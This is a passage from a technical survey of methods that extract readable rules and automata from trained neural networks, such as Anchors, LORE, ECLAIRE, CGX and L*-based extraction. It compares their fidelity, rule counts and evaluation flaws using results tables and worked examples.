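meaning that the network gives the same answer for at least a share $\tau$ of the altered cases that still satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\tau = 0.95$. For a classifier of census incomes, one anchor was "no capital gain or loss, and never married", which almost guaranteed the answer "$50,000 or less". When the rule does not apply, it gives no information about what the classifier will answer.

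For tabular data, the program creates altered cases by keeping the features in the rule fixed and copying the others from a random row of real data. It builds the rule one condition at a time, using more queries on the candidates that look best. Suppose three conditions have preserved the answer in 46, 44 and 20 out of 50 queries. The third is clearly worse, so the program concentrates on the first two until the better one is clear or the remaining difference is too small to matter. Statisticians call this allocation problem a multi-armed bandit. The program keeps the ten best rules at each length and returns the one with the highest coverage among those that meet the required precision with high confidence.

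Precision stayed high on test data for a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. The last column gives the precision of LIME explanations when users apply them to every case.

| Task | Precision of anchors | Average coverage of an anchor | Precision of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 95.6% | 7.6% | 79.6% |
| Reoffending after prison | 93.4% | 1.1% | 65.7% |
| Loans | 96.7% | 16.6% | 77.0% |

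The result for reoffending is below 95% because the guarantee covers the altered cases, not the people in the test data. Low coverage is a bigger weakness. An average anchor for that network applies to about one person in 90, so describing the whole network would take a great many anchors. For a case near the network's decision boundary, almost any change alters the answer, so the anchor has to fix nearly every feature. One anchor in the paper has nine conditions.

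Anchors also have a version of the constant-answer problem. If a network outputs "no" 95% of the time, almost any condition is precise enough to anchor a "no". Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this by training on balanced versions of their tabular datasets, but someone explaining a network for a rare disease could not rely on balanced data.

Their user study is more informative than those for RuleMatrix and MUSE because it asked people to predict the classifier's own answers on new cases. The 26 participants, all students with some training in machine learning, could also answer "I don't know".

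| Participants had seen | Census: correct when they answered | Census: share answered | Reoffending: correct when they answered | Reoffending: share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 95.8% | 45.4% |

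People shown anchors were better at judging when not to predict. After one explanation on the census task, those shown LIME predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while those shown an anchor predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. Which result is better depends on how much harm a mistake does, but for medical or legal decisions the anchor result seems clearly preferable.

An anchor doesn't show what would have changed the answer. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a method called LORE. LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate about 1,000 inputs close to the case, half with the same answer and half with the opposite one. The algorithm alters and recombines inputs over ten generations, keeping those that resemble the case and get the required answer. LORE then fits a decision tree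 to these inputs and the network's answers.

In one of the paper's examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's path through the tree gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny". LORE also looks for paths that end in "grant" and reports those that require the fewest changes to the application. Here, either an income above 900 or a different job would be enough, while the other paths require two changes.

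These suggestions were often wrong. In a comparison of ways to generate neighbours, averaged over several classifiers and datasets, the classifier's output for the altered case matched the prediction of LORE's tree only 59% of the time. The other ways of generating neighbours scored 35% to 50%. LORE's suggestions probably fail because it changes the case as little as possible, so the altered case lies just past the tree's cut-off, where a small error in the tree matters most. For example, the clerk might raise his income to 901 when the network's real threshold is 950.

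The tree matched the classifier on 99% of the generated inputs, but LORE had fitted the tree to those same inputs. A more informative test is whether the tree matches a neural network on the case it is supposed to explain. It did so for 98.0% of cases in German credit data, 98.7% in data about criminal defendants and 91.8% in census income data. LIME scored 100%, 90.2% and 99.8% respectively, so LORE did better only on the defendant data.

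LORE's randomness also affects its explanations. Guidotti and colleagues ran it ten times on each case and measured how much the sets of features in the rules overlapped, with 1 meaning identical sets. For neural networks, the average overlap was between 0.69 and 0.83, compared with 0.53 to 0.79 for Anchors. Two people who ask for an explanation of the same decision may therefore get rules about different features. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) says that rules from LORE and similar tools also tend to be overcomplicated, and attributes this to the greedy way these tools grow their trees.

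### Evolving rule sets to match a network

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) return to describing a whole network. Their program starts with 100 random rule sets and alters and recombines them for 200 generations, favouring those that best match the network's answers. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions in total. All rules that apply to a case vote on the answer. A condition can compare two features or raise a feature to a power, which makes some rules harder to read than those in a Bayesian rule list.

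NeuroRule was tested on networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, trained on three medical datasets. Each network was trained only on patients with ordinary values, for example the middle 80% of the data. The tests included other ordinary patients and patients with extreme values.

The paper reports accuracy on the true labels and not fidelity, and often the one can't be recovered from the other. On the diabetes data, the network was right for 74.9% of ordinary patients and the short rule sets for 72.4%, which is compatible with any fidelity between 47.3% and 97.5%. The breast cancer results allow firmer conclusions. These are the accuracies for the version that favours short rule sets, with networks trained on the middle 80%:

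| Patients | Network | Rules learned from the true labels | Rules learned from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values | 100% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| Extreme values | 75.9% | 92.2% | 92.5% |

The network made no mistakes on the ordinary patients, so accuracy and fidelity are the same there. The rules learned from the network have 94.7% fidelity, while the rules that a program learned from the true labels, without using the network, have 95.3%. On these patients, NeuroRule's rules capture nothing specific to the network.

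The gap in accuracy on patients with extreme values means that the rules and the network disagree in at least 16.6% of these cases. Kodavanti and colleagues treat the rules' higher accuracy as a success and suggest that the rules have captured general principles. That may be true, and it would make the rules good classifiers, but by Zhou's argument they fail as explanations because they do not show the network's mistakes on the patients for whom it is least reliable.

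The most useful result is that favouring short rule sets cut the average number of conditions for breast cancer from 38.6 to 1.5 without reducing accuracy on ordinary patients. On the other two datasets, the average fell from 75–197 to 5–14, and accuracy hardly changed. Most of the conditions in the longer rule sets were evidently not needed for accuracy.

The paper also tests NeuroRule without the original data, by drawing each feature's value at random from its full range and letting the network label the results. For ordinary heart patients, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. The paper suggests that the network gives unreliable answers where it had little training data and that the rules then imitate those answers. Burger described the same problem with unrealistic queries.

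NeuroRule's fidelity of about 95% on ordinary breast cancer patients is close to what RuleMatrix achieved on breast cancer data in 2018, and both networks were small. Neural networks still seem harder to imitate than other models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical models that it could only query. The surrogates were off by 0.126 in log-odds on average, but by 0.269 for neural networks, enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 57%. The researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to imitate.

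## Building rules from hidden layers, 2016 onwards

RuleMatrix uses only a network's answers. To produce each answer, the network computes hidden activations, which might reveal patterns that a rule learner would miss in the answers alone. In 2001, CRED used these activations to extract rules from networks with one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended CRED to networks of any depth.

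### Trees for every layer

CRED starts with a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from its hidden activations. In one example, the tree gives the rule "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1". A reader can't tell what "h₂ > 0.5" means, so CRED fits a second tree that predicts from the inputs whether h₂ exceeds 0.5, and a third tree for h₁ ≤ 0.6. It then replaces each hidden-unit condition with the input rules from the matching tree.

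DeepRED does the same, one layer at a time, from the last hidden layer back to the inputs. To get data for each tree, it runs the training inputs through the network, records the activations in one layer, and labels each input by whether the condition on the next layer holds.

Substituting term by term in this way multiplies the number of rules. Suppose a network has three hidden layers, and one rule with two conditions describes a class in terms of the third layer. Suppose every condition has three possible replacements in the layer before, each with two conditions. The first substitution then gives 3 × 3 = 9 rules, one for each combination of replacements.

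| Rules in terms of | Number of rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Third hidden layer | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 9 | 4 |
| First hidden layer | 729 | 8 |
| Inputs | 4,782,969 | 16 |

If each of $x$ rules has $y$ conditions and each condition has $z$ replacements, one step produces $x z^y$ rules. The actual number is lower because DeepRED deletes the many combined rules with contradictory conditions, such as an input being both below 0.1 and above 0.2. Even so, 65 of its 141 runs exceeded 10 GB of memory or 24 hours. For a network that distinguished handwritten ones from other digits, only four of 21 runs finished, and all four needed a preliminary step that removed unimportant pixels.

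DeepRED's clearest success was on a network that computes parity, meaning whether an odd number of its eight yes-or-no inputs are on. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, DeepRED produced rules that matched the network on all the others, whereas C4.5 trees fitted to the network's outputs never did better than chance. DeepRED's rules could cover the missing combinations because each layer of the network handles only a small part of the problem. In a four-input version that first combines the inputs in pairs, four well-chosen examples out of 16 are enough, since they include every combination within each pair.

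Zilke and colleagues concluded that access to a network's structure is a clear benefit, but their test favoured DeepRED. They built the network by hand, so its hidden units had clearly defined functions, which the units of a trained network may not have. They also gave C4.5 only the same 150 combinations of inputs, although the network could quickly have labelled all 256. With 30 inputs there would be about a billion combinations to label, and access to the hidden layers could be a real advantage. The extracted rules were also unreadable. They had 1,024 conditions, because expressing "an odd number of inputs are on" takes 128 rules of eight conditions each when a rule can only join conditions with "and".

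On two other artificial problems, DeepRED did better than C4.5 where the classes depended on whether one feature was greater than another, which a tree can't easily express, and much worse where a small tree was enough.

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) made the method more practical. Its program, REM-D, uses the newer C5.0 and merges rules as soon as it has them, so it can discard contradictory rules before fitting trees for the next layer. REM-D's worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of layers and the number of conditions per rule.

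REM-D typically took less than three minutes to extract rules from a network with two hidden layers that distinguishes ductal from lobular breast tumours by the activity of 1,004 genes. It produced a median of 137 rules with about four conditions each. Close to 80% of the rules for lobular tumours that used the gene CDH1 set an upper limit on its activity, which agrees with earlier findings that the gene is less active in those tumours. This makes the rules biologically plausible, but it isn't evidence about the network in particular, since rules learned directly from the true labels could show the same pattern.

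### Substituting whole antecedents

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the multiplication by replacing a rule's whole antecedent at once. Their program, ECLAIRE, does the following for each hidden layer:

1. Fit rules that predict the network's answer from the activations in that layer.
2. For each rule, label every training input by whether the whole antecedent holds.
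3. Fit new rules that predict this label from the inputs.
4. Add the new rules that predict "holds" to the final set, with the class of the original rule.

All the rules then vote on each case. If each of three hidden layers has one rule, and each rule has three replacements, ECLAIRE produces nine rules, compared with almost five million in the term-by-term example above. It also goes straight from each layer to the inputs, so errors in one layer's rules don't carry into the next, and it can process the layers in parallel.

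ECLAIRE's running time is at most of the order $dN^3m$, where $d$ is the number of hidden layers, $N$ the number of training inputs and $m$ the largest number of units in a layer. A tree fitted to $N$ cases has at most $N$ leaves, so it gives at most $N$ rules. Each rule needs another run of C5.0, which takes time of the order $N^2m$.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and with a pedagogical baseline, C5.0 fitted to the network's predictions. The tasks included identifying gamma rays in telescope data (MAGIC), neutrinos in detector data (MiniBooNE), oestrogen-receptor status in breast tumours (MB-ER) and the 26 letters of the alphabet.

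| Task | C5.0 on answers: fidelity | Rules | REM-D: fidelity | Rules | ECLAIRE: fidelity | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% | 1 | 88.2% | 3,337 | 91.4% | 87 |
| MB-ER | 93.0% | 22 | 92.3% | 1,573 | 94.7% | 48 |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 58 | 81.1% | 3,617 | 87.4% | 396 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1% | 151 | 87.3% | 1,183 | 94.6% | 1,485 |
| Letters | 60.3% | 468 | 4.0% | 13,144 | 55.7% | 1,219 |

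All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the one that did best on the test data.

ECLAIRE clearly improves on REM-D, and its rule counts also vary much less between runs. On XOR, the standard deviation across five runs was 6,281 rules for REM-D and 16 for ECLAIRE. Shams and colleagues had suggested that some trained networks are more interpretable than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead attribute the variation to REM-D, because small changes in the data change its trees and term-by-term substitution multiplies the differences. ECLAIRE's steadier counts support their explanation.

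The advantage over the pedagogical baseline is much less impressive. Except on XOR, ECLAIRE gains at most two points and produces two to ten times as many rules. On MiniBooNE, it gains half a point but takes 49 minutes, compared with a minute and a half for the baseline. Using half of the training inputs cut ECLAIRE's running time and number of rules by about half and lowered fidelity by less than half a point, but hundreds of rules remained.

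On letters, ECLAIRE does worse than the baseline. According to the paper, this is because with 26 classes, each antecedent on a hidden layer holds for only a few inputs, and C5.0 handles such an imbalance badly. The choice of tree program mattered far more than the hidden layers. When CART replaced C5.0 throughout, ECLAIRE's fidelity rose from 55.7% to 85.3%, and the baseline's from 60.3% to 85.2%. With CART, ECLAIRE needed 3,706 rules and the baseline 1,094, though their fidelity differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

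A variant of ECLAIRE that also counted votes from rules fitted directly to the inputs reached 88.8% on letters, so the hidden layers may help there. But it had about 4,800 rules, and combining many sets of rules tends to improve predictions wherever the rules come from. A vote among several trees fitted only to the network's outputs would have been a useful comparison.

### Why greedy trees fail on XOR

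The hidden layers seemed necessary only on the XOR dataset. It consists of 1,000 cases with ten features, each a random number between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if exactly one of the first two features is above 0.5, and the other eight features are irrelevant. The network learned this with 96.6% accuracy, but C5.0, fitted to the network's predictions, returned only a default rule.

On these data, no single split helps a greedy tree program. Half of the cases with a high first feature have the label 1 (those with a low second feature), and so do half of the cases with a low first feature. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) proves that under certain conditions a greedy program will choose an irrelevant feature over a relevant one, while a program that looks two splits ahead can find the right pair. Blanc and Lange (2020), in *Provable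 guarantees for decision tree induction*, note that a tree of size 4 can compute a function like this, but a greedy program may build a tree of exponential size before it does better than chance.

A hidden layer can split XOR into easier parts. For example, one hidden unit might be active only when both features are high. A greedy tree can learn when that unit is active because splitting on the first feature alone helps. The unit is never active when that feature is low, and is active half the time when it is high. ECLAIRE's rules for XOR also rarely mentioned the irrelevant features, while REM-D's often did.

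Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested only one pedagogical method, and it relied on a greedy program. The 53% therefore may not confirm their claim that XOR is hard for pedagogical methods in general.

### Searching for whole rules

*CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaced the greedy trees with column generation. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) had developed this approach for learning rule sets that answer "yes" when at least one rule holds. The method minimises the number of positive cases that no rule covers plus the number of times a rule covers a negative case. It also limits the total size of the set, counting each rule as one plus its number of conditions.

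There are too many possible rules to list, so the program starts with a few and solves a relaxed problem in which it can include a fraction of a rule. The solution gives each positive case $i$ a price $\mu_i$, which is what covering that case is currently worth, and gives each unit of size a price $\lambda$. The program then looks for a new rule with $c$ conditions that satisfies

$$(\text{negative cases covered}) - \sum_{\text{positive cases covered}}\mu_i + \lambda(1+c) < 0.$$

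For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2 and a rule with two conditions covers one negative case and four positive cases weighted 0.9 each. The left-hand side is 1 − 3.6 + 0.6 = −2, so the program adds the rule and solves the relaxed problem again. When no remaining rule passes this test, the relaxed problem is solved, and its value is a lower bound on the loss of any rule set within the size limit. This works for up to a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred yes-or-no features. For larger datasets, Dash and colleagues use time limits and random samples, usually without the guarantee.

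Hemker and colleagues adapted this method to penalise the number of rules and the number of conditions separately. CGX-ped, the pedagogical version of their program, applies the adapted method to the inputs and the network's predictions. CGX-dec also uses the hidden layers. The team compared both versions with other rule learners fitted to the network's predictions, including RIPPER, a greedy program that adds rules one at a time, and the Bayesian rule sets of Wang, Rudin and colleagues.

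| Method | Hidden layers? | XOR: fidelity | XOR: rules | MAGIC: fidelity | MAGIC: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | no | 53.0% | 1 | 85.4% | 58 |
| RIPPER | no | 53.5% | 7 | 91.9% | 152 |
| Bayesian rule sets | no | 91.3% | 9 | 84.6% | 6 |
| CGX-ped | no | 92.4% | 4 | 90.4% | 5 |
| ECLAIRE | yes | 91.4% | 87 | 87.4% | 396 |
| CGX-dec | yes | 92.4% | 4 | 91.5% | 7 |

The XOR results overturn the earlier interpretation. Bayesian rule sets and CGX-ped had no access to the hidden layers, yet they matched the network about as well as ECLAIRE while using at most a tenth as many rules. Both greedy pedagogical programs stayed near 53% because of their greedy search, since the answers alone contained enough information to find the pattern. The rule "first feature high and second feature low" covers a quarter of all inputs, and the right answer for all of them is 1. Neither condition is useful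 alone, but any program that evaluates them together will rate the rule highly.

Greedy search doesn't always fail this badly. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, trained an ordinary decision tree from the Weka toolkit on the true labels of an XOR dataset with the same design, and it was 84.4% accurate. A greedy tree can succeed by luck, because once it happens to split on one relevant feature, the other becomes informative. The C5.0 runs used winnowing, which discards seemingly unimportant features before the tree grows, and this probably removed both relevant features. When Trieu and Son made the label depend on three features in the same way, the Weka tree's accuracy fell to 52.3%.

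A Bayesian rule list should also be able to pass the XOR test, because it mines whole antecedents before selecting any, as in the tic-tac-toe experiment. Two rules and a default are enough: if the first feature is high and the second low, then 1; else if the first is low and the second high, then 1; else 0. But RuleMatrix would probably still fail, because it adds a cut-off to a numerical feature only if that cut-off alone helps predict the network's outputs, and on XOR none does. Fixed cut-offs, such as the quartiles of each feature, would avoid the problem.

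Vidal and Ferry point out that exact solvers for trees, rule lists and rule sets can also be used to learn surrogates. A comparison between pedagogical and decompositional extraction should therefore use the strongest available search for both methods, which the early comparisons did not do.

XOR is also a limited test of whether rules explain a network. CGX-ped's rules were 96.7% accurate with 92.4% fidelity, and the Bayesian rule sets were 95.5% accurate with 91.3% fidelity. Both matched the formula behind the data better than they matched the network, which had learned that formula imperfectly. By Zhou's argument, this is good for a classifier but a shortcoming in an explanation of the network.

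On the other tasks, the fidelity of Bayesian rule sets was three to seven points lower than that of CGX-ped. Their rules were also longer, with 58 conditions on MB-ER compared with 17 for CGX-ped.

### What the hidden layers add to CGX

CGX-dec starts from the rules of CGX-ped and tries to correct their mistakes. It labels each training input by whether those rules disagree with the network, then fits rules that predict these disagreements from the activations in each hidden layer. For each such rule, it looks for the combination of input conditions that best reproduces it. It adds the result to the rule set only if this raises fidelity, so CGX-dec matches the network at least as well as CGX-ped on the training data.

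On XOR, the method found nothing worth adding. On the four other tasks, the hidden layers raised fidelity by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The largest gain was on credit data from FICO, where the network's own accuracy was just over 70%. Hemker and colleagues conclude that hidden layers help more on harder tasks. They may be right, but they tested only five tasks, and most of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

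The improvement over ECLAIRE looks much larger, especially in the number of rules. On MB-ER, both programs reached 94.7% fidelity, but CGX-dec used about six rules and ECLAIRE used 48. On MAGIC, CGX-dec reached 91.5% fidelity with about seven rules, while ECLAIRE reached 87.4% with 396. The difference in size is surely real, but the four-point difference in fidelity is less certain, because most of the scores for ECLAIRE and C5.0 are identical to those published in 2021 and so probably come from different trained networks.

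The paper's table also contains errors. For FICO, it lists C5.0 and ECLAIRE with higher accuracy than the network and much lower fidelity than the other methods. Someone probably swapped the two columns, so these entries are best ignored. For MAGIC, it lists 11.6 conditions for both CGX-ped and CGX-dec, although CGX-dec contains all of CGX-ped's rules and more.

Hemker and colleagues also tested alignment, by which they mean whether the rules rely on the same features as the network. They ranked features by their importance in the rules and compared this with rankings for the network from LIME and SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an answer among the features. The score was

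$$(1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1}p^{\,d-1}A_d,$$

where $A_d$ is the share of features that the top $d$ places of both rankings have in common, and $p$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly lower places lose weight. If the network's ranking is age, income, job and the rules' ranking is income, age, job, then $A_1 = 0$ and $A_2 = A_3 = 1$. CGX-dec scored higher than ECLAIRE on every dataset, by 10–20%. This goes further than measuring fidelity. But LIME and SHAP only estimate what the network relies on, so the result shows that CGX-dec agrees better with two other explanation methods, which could be wrong in the same way.

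The last test measured stability. With the network and data fixed, CGX returned the same rules for every random seed, while ECLAIRE's rules changed. This is useful in practice because two people who run CGX on the same network and data will get the same rules. But other rule sets may match the network almost as well, even though a program without randomness returns the same set each time.

A rule in the finished set contains no trace of the hidden layer used to find it. CGX-dec keeps a rule because it improves the match with the network's answers, the same standard a pedagogical method uses. ECLAIRE and DeepRED also end with rules that connect inputs to answers. These methods are called decompositional because of how they find their rules, and the name doesn't imply that the network computes its answers in the way the rules describe.

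### A baseline for the tumour results

On the task of telling ductal from lobular tumours (MB-HIST), very different methods got almost the same fidelity.

| Method | Fidelity | Accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 on the network's answers | 89.3% | 87.9% | 13 |
| REM-D | 89.4% | 89.4% | 71 |
| ECLAIRE | 89.4% | 88.9% | 30 |
| CGX-ped | 89.1% | 89.4% | 5 |
| CGX-dec | 89.6% | 90.2% | 7 |

Of the 1,694 tumours, 1,547 are ductal, so an empty list that always predicts "ductal" is 91.3% accurate. None of these rule sets is as accurate.

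The fidelity of always answering "ductal" is harder to determine, because it depends on how often the network gives that answer, and the papers don't report this. The network in the ECLAIRE study was 91.2% accurate. The bounds that relate accuracy to fidelity put the constant answer's fidelity to that network between 82.5% and 99.9%. ECLAIRE's fidelity of 89.4% could therefore be higher or lower than the constant answer's, which requires no rules.

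The network's AUC of 88.4% allows a rough estimate of the skill score. If the researchers computed the AUC from the network's final answers, it equals the average of the network's accuracies on the two tumour types. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that the network answered "ductal" for about 85% of patients. ECLAIRE's rules would then disagree with the network in 10.6% of cases and the constant answer would disagree in about 15%, which gives a skill score of about 0.3. The rules' own AUC of 77.4%, compared with 50% for a constant answer, also suggests that they do more than repeat the majority class. But a skill score of 0.3 is a much weaker result than a fidelity of 89% suggests. The MAGIC results are more convincing, since the larger class there makes up only 65% of cases.

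### Keeping the hidden conditions

xDNN(ASP), the program that Trieu and Son published in January 2026, fits trees layer by layer like DeepRED but leaves out the substitution. It keeps each condition on a hidden unit as an intermediate step in a logic program. Their example is a small network that computes XOR from two yes-or-no inputs, with four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. The program amounts to this:

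1. The answer is 0 if unit 0 in the second layer is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
2. Unit 0 in the second layer is at most −0.372 if unit 1 in the first layer is at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
3. Unit 1 in the first layer is at most 0.223 if both inputs are off, and above 0.746 if both are on.

Each condition appears once and other rules can refer to it, so the conditions don't multiply. Trieu and Son say that the program grows in proportion to the size of the network. A reader can also follow the steps to see that this network detects when its inputs are equal. The exact thresholds mean little, though, because the network was trained on only four different inputs, and the threshold of 0.746 is the unit's activation for one of them.

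Trieu and Son tested the system on two artificial datasets with ten features. For the first, which copies the XOR design of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, they used networks with one hidden layer. The best network was 96.3% accurate and the program extracted from it 94%. Trieu and Son call the closeness of these two accuracies fidelity, but it doesn't measure how often the answers match. With these accuracies, the network and the program could agree on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of cases. On the second dataset, a version with three relevant features, the network was 91.9% accurate and the program 83.4%, so they disagreed on at least 8.5% of cases.

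ECLAIRE was less consistent on one of the same XOR designs, with 99.5% accuracy on one part of the data and about 65% on another. But with a single hidden layer there is only one substitution to avoid, so the XOR experiment doesn't test the system's main advantage, which should appear in deeper networks.

Trieu and Son also used the program to find out which hidden units matter. They scored each unit by multiplying how often it appears in the "then" parts of rules by how often it appears in the "if" parts. A few of the 128 units had most of the total score. They trained a new network with ten hidden units, and it was 92.1% accurate, slightly better than the original. This shows that ten units are enough for the task. They did not test whether the original network relied on the high-scoring units, which would have required switching those units off and seeing whether its answers changed.

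Keeping the hidden conditions makes the rules harder to read. Trieu and Son acknowledge that a program proportional in size to the network may be hard to inspect, and they recommend it more for analysing features and units than for reading. Most of its conditions would also refer to units with no meaning a reader could name. A reader can work out what unit 1 does in the small example because it depends on two inputs, but could rarely do so for a unit that depends on a thousand gene activities.

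## From tables to text, images and language models, 2017 onwards

Most of the networks described so far take named inputs, such as blood pressure or the activity of a gene, which a rule list can use in its antecedents. Image networks start from pixels. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021), in *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, point out that single pixels are hard to interpret, which is why people rarely use rules for images. Many text networks turn each word into a vector of hundreds of numbers, which are no easier to name.

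Words are readable, but a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them and each occurs in few texts. At the 10% minimum support that Letham and colleagues used for stroke prediction, antecedent mining would discard almost the whole vocabulary. Much of the work on text and images has therefore gone into finding suitable conditions before rule learning starts.

### Phrases as rules

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a text one word at a time and updates a memory, which is a row of numbers:

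$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t.$$

$\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content at word $t$. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and the gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters. Both lie between 0 and 1. The final memory is therefore a sum with one term per word, and each term is multiplied by every later forget gate. If "great" adds 2 to an entry of the memory and a later "but" has a forget gate of 0.1, 0.2 remains.

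In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) convert these terms into factors by which each word multiplies the network's unnormalised score for each class. They collect strings of up to five words with factors above 1.1 and score each string by the ratio of its average effects on the two classes. If "hidden gem" multiplied the positive score by 3 and the negative score by 0.5, it would score 6 for "positive".

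To classify a text, their program searches for the phrases in order of score, and the first one it finds determines the answer. This is a rule list whose antecedents have the form "the text contains this phrase". But the order is cruder than in a Bayesian rule list, because a phrase's score averages over every text that contains it, including those that a higher-scoring phrase has already classified.

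The table gives the accuracy of the network and the phrase list on restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, sentences from film reviews, and questions about films. Murdoch and Szlam don't report fidelity, so the last column gives bounds on it calculated from the accuracies.

| Task | LSTM accuracy | Phrase list accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.3% | 86.5% | 81.8–91.2% |
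| Film review sentences | 87.3% | 76.2% | 63.5–88.9% |
| Questions about films | 80.1% | 74.3% | 54.4–94.2% |

An older model that only counts words reached 82.6% on the film sentences, so the phrase list isn't an especially good classifier either. Its mistakes mostly come from ignoring context. It labels a review that calls the ending implausible as positive because the review contains "happy ending", and it labels one that praises a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess" as negative because of the word "mess". The LSTM classified both correctly. The list shows which phrases usually affect the network's prediction, but not how the network handles the rest of the sentence.

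### Automata from recurrent networks

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which means it carries a state from one input to the next. Phrases can't describe a pattern that runs through a whole sequence, such as whether every opening bracket has a closing one. A finite automaton can describe some of these patterns. It has a fixed set of states and rules such as "in state A, if the next symbol is 0, go to state B". It accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol.

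In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extract automata with L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* needs a teacher that can answer two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether the target accepts a given sequence. For an equivalence query, it says whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, gives a counterexample.

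Suppose the target accepts sequences of 0s and 1s that never contain two 0s in a row. L* starts with membership queries for the empty sequence, "0" and "1". All three are accepted, so it proposes an automaton with one state that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample "00". This shows that the empty sequence and "0" must lead to different states, because adding a 0 is allowed after the first but not after the second. A few more membership queries give the correct automaton, which has three states: the last symbol was not a 0, the last symbol was a 0, and two 0s have already occurred together.

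With a network as the teacher, membership queries only require running the network. Equivalence queries are harder, because the network's state is a row of continuous numbers and there are infinitely many sequences to check. Weiss and colleagues divide the possible hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. They begin with a single region and repeat these steps:

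1. Search for a sequence on which L*'s automaton and the rough one disagree.
2. Run the network on that sequence.
3. If L*'s automaton is wrong, give L* the sequence as a counterexample.
4. If the rough automaton is wrong, split one of its regions and compare again.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, so the extracted automaton never has more states than the network's behaviour requires. The method can still miss disagreements, because the two automata can agree with each other while the network differs from both.

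For networks trained on seven simple benchmark languages, the method found each correct automaton in less than two seconds. With more complicated random languages, it recovered the exact target language in 36 of 54 experiments, with a limit of 30 seconds per experiment.

Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on text with nested brackets and compared their method of searching for counterexamples with random sampling. Random sampling produced automata that handled brackets only two or three levels deep and matched the networks on 87.1% and 94.2% of the training sequences. The new method produced automata that handled eight levels and matched both networks on 99.98% of the sequences. It also found an unbalanced sequence that one network wrongly accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training sequences.

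Extraction fails when a network has learned something messy. One LSTM recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test sequences. Within a few seconds, the method found that the network also wrongly accepts "25.net". After about three minutes, L* had proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training sequences. The automaton was not a useful explanation, but the counterexamples were still useful because they revealed errors that the random test set had missed.

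### Rules for whole documents

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, wanted rules for a network with two hidden layers that sorts newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. The network's input was a weighted count of 30,346 words, too many for a rule learner to handle comfortably. They reduced them in four steps:

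1. For each post, calculate how a small increase in each word's value would change the network's output for the class it predicted.
2. Replace each word by 1 if it is present and raises that output, −1 if it is present and lowers it, and 0 if it is absent.
3. Keep the 1,000 most informative words.
4. For each class, use RIPPER to fit rules that predict when the network chooses it.

On average, the network assigned 95% of the posts that the rules put in a class to that same class (precision), but the rules found only 69% of the posts that the network put there (recall). The average F-score across classes, which combines the two, was 0.80. Posts about space were easiest, with an F-score of 0.90, because a single word often identifies them. Electronics scored 0.75 and needed rules with many conditions. One of these rules works mainly by excluding the other three classes, and requires "used"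 to be present with a value of 1 and eight other words, including "key", "people" and "medication", to be absent.

These scores are probably too high, because RIPPER's results varied by 10 to 18% between runs and Sushil and colleagues kept the best result from many runs with 50 random seeds.

A more serious problem is that the features contain information about the network's answer. Suppose "orbit" always raises the output for space and lowers the others. In a post with "orbit", step 2 gives the word a 1 if the network answered "space" and a −1 if it answered anything else. The rule "if orbit = 1, then space" would be right every time, even if the word often had little effect on the network's answer. Nobody could apply that rule to a new post without running the network first. Using the gradient for a fixed class, whatever the network predicted, would prevent this.

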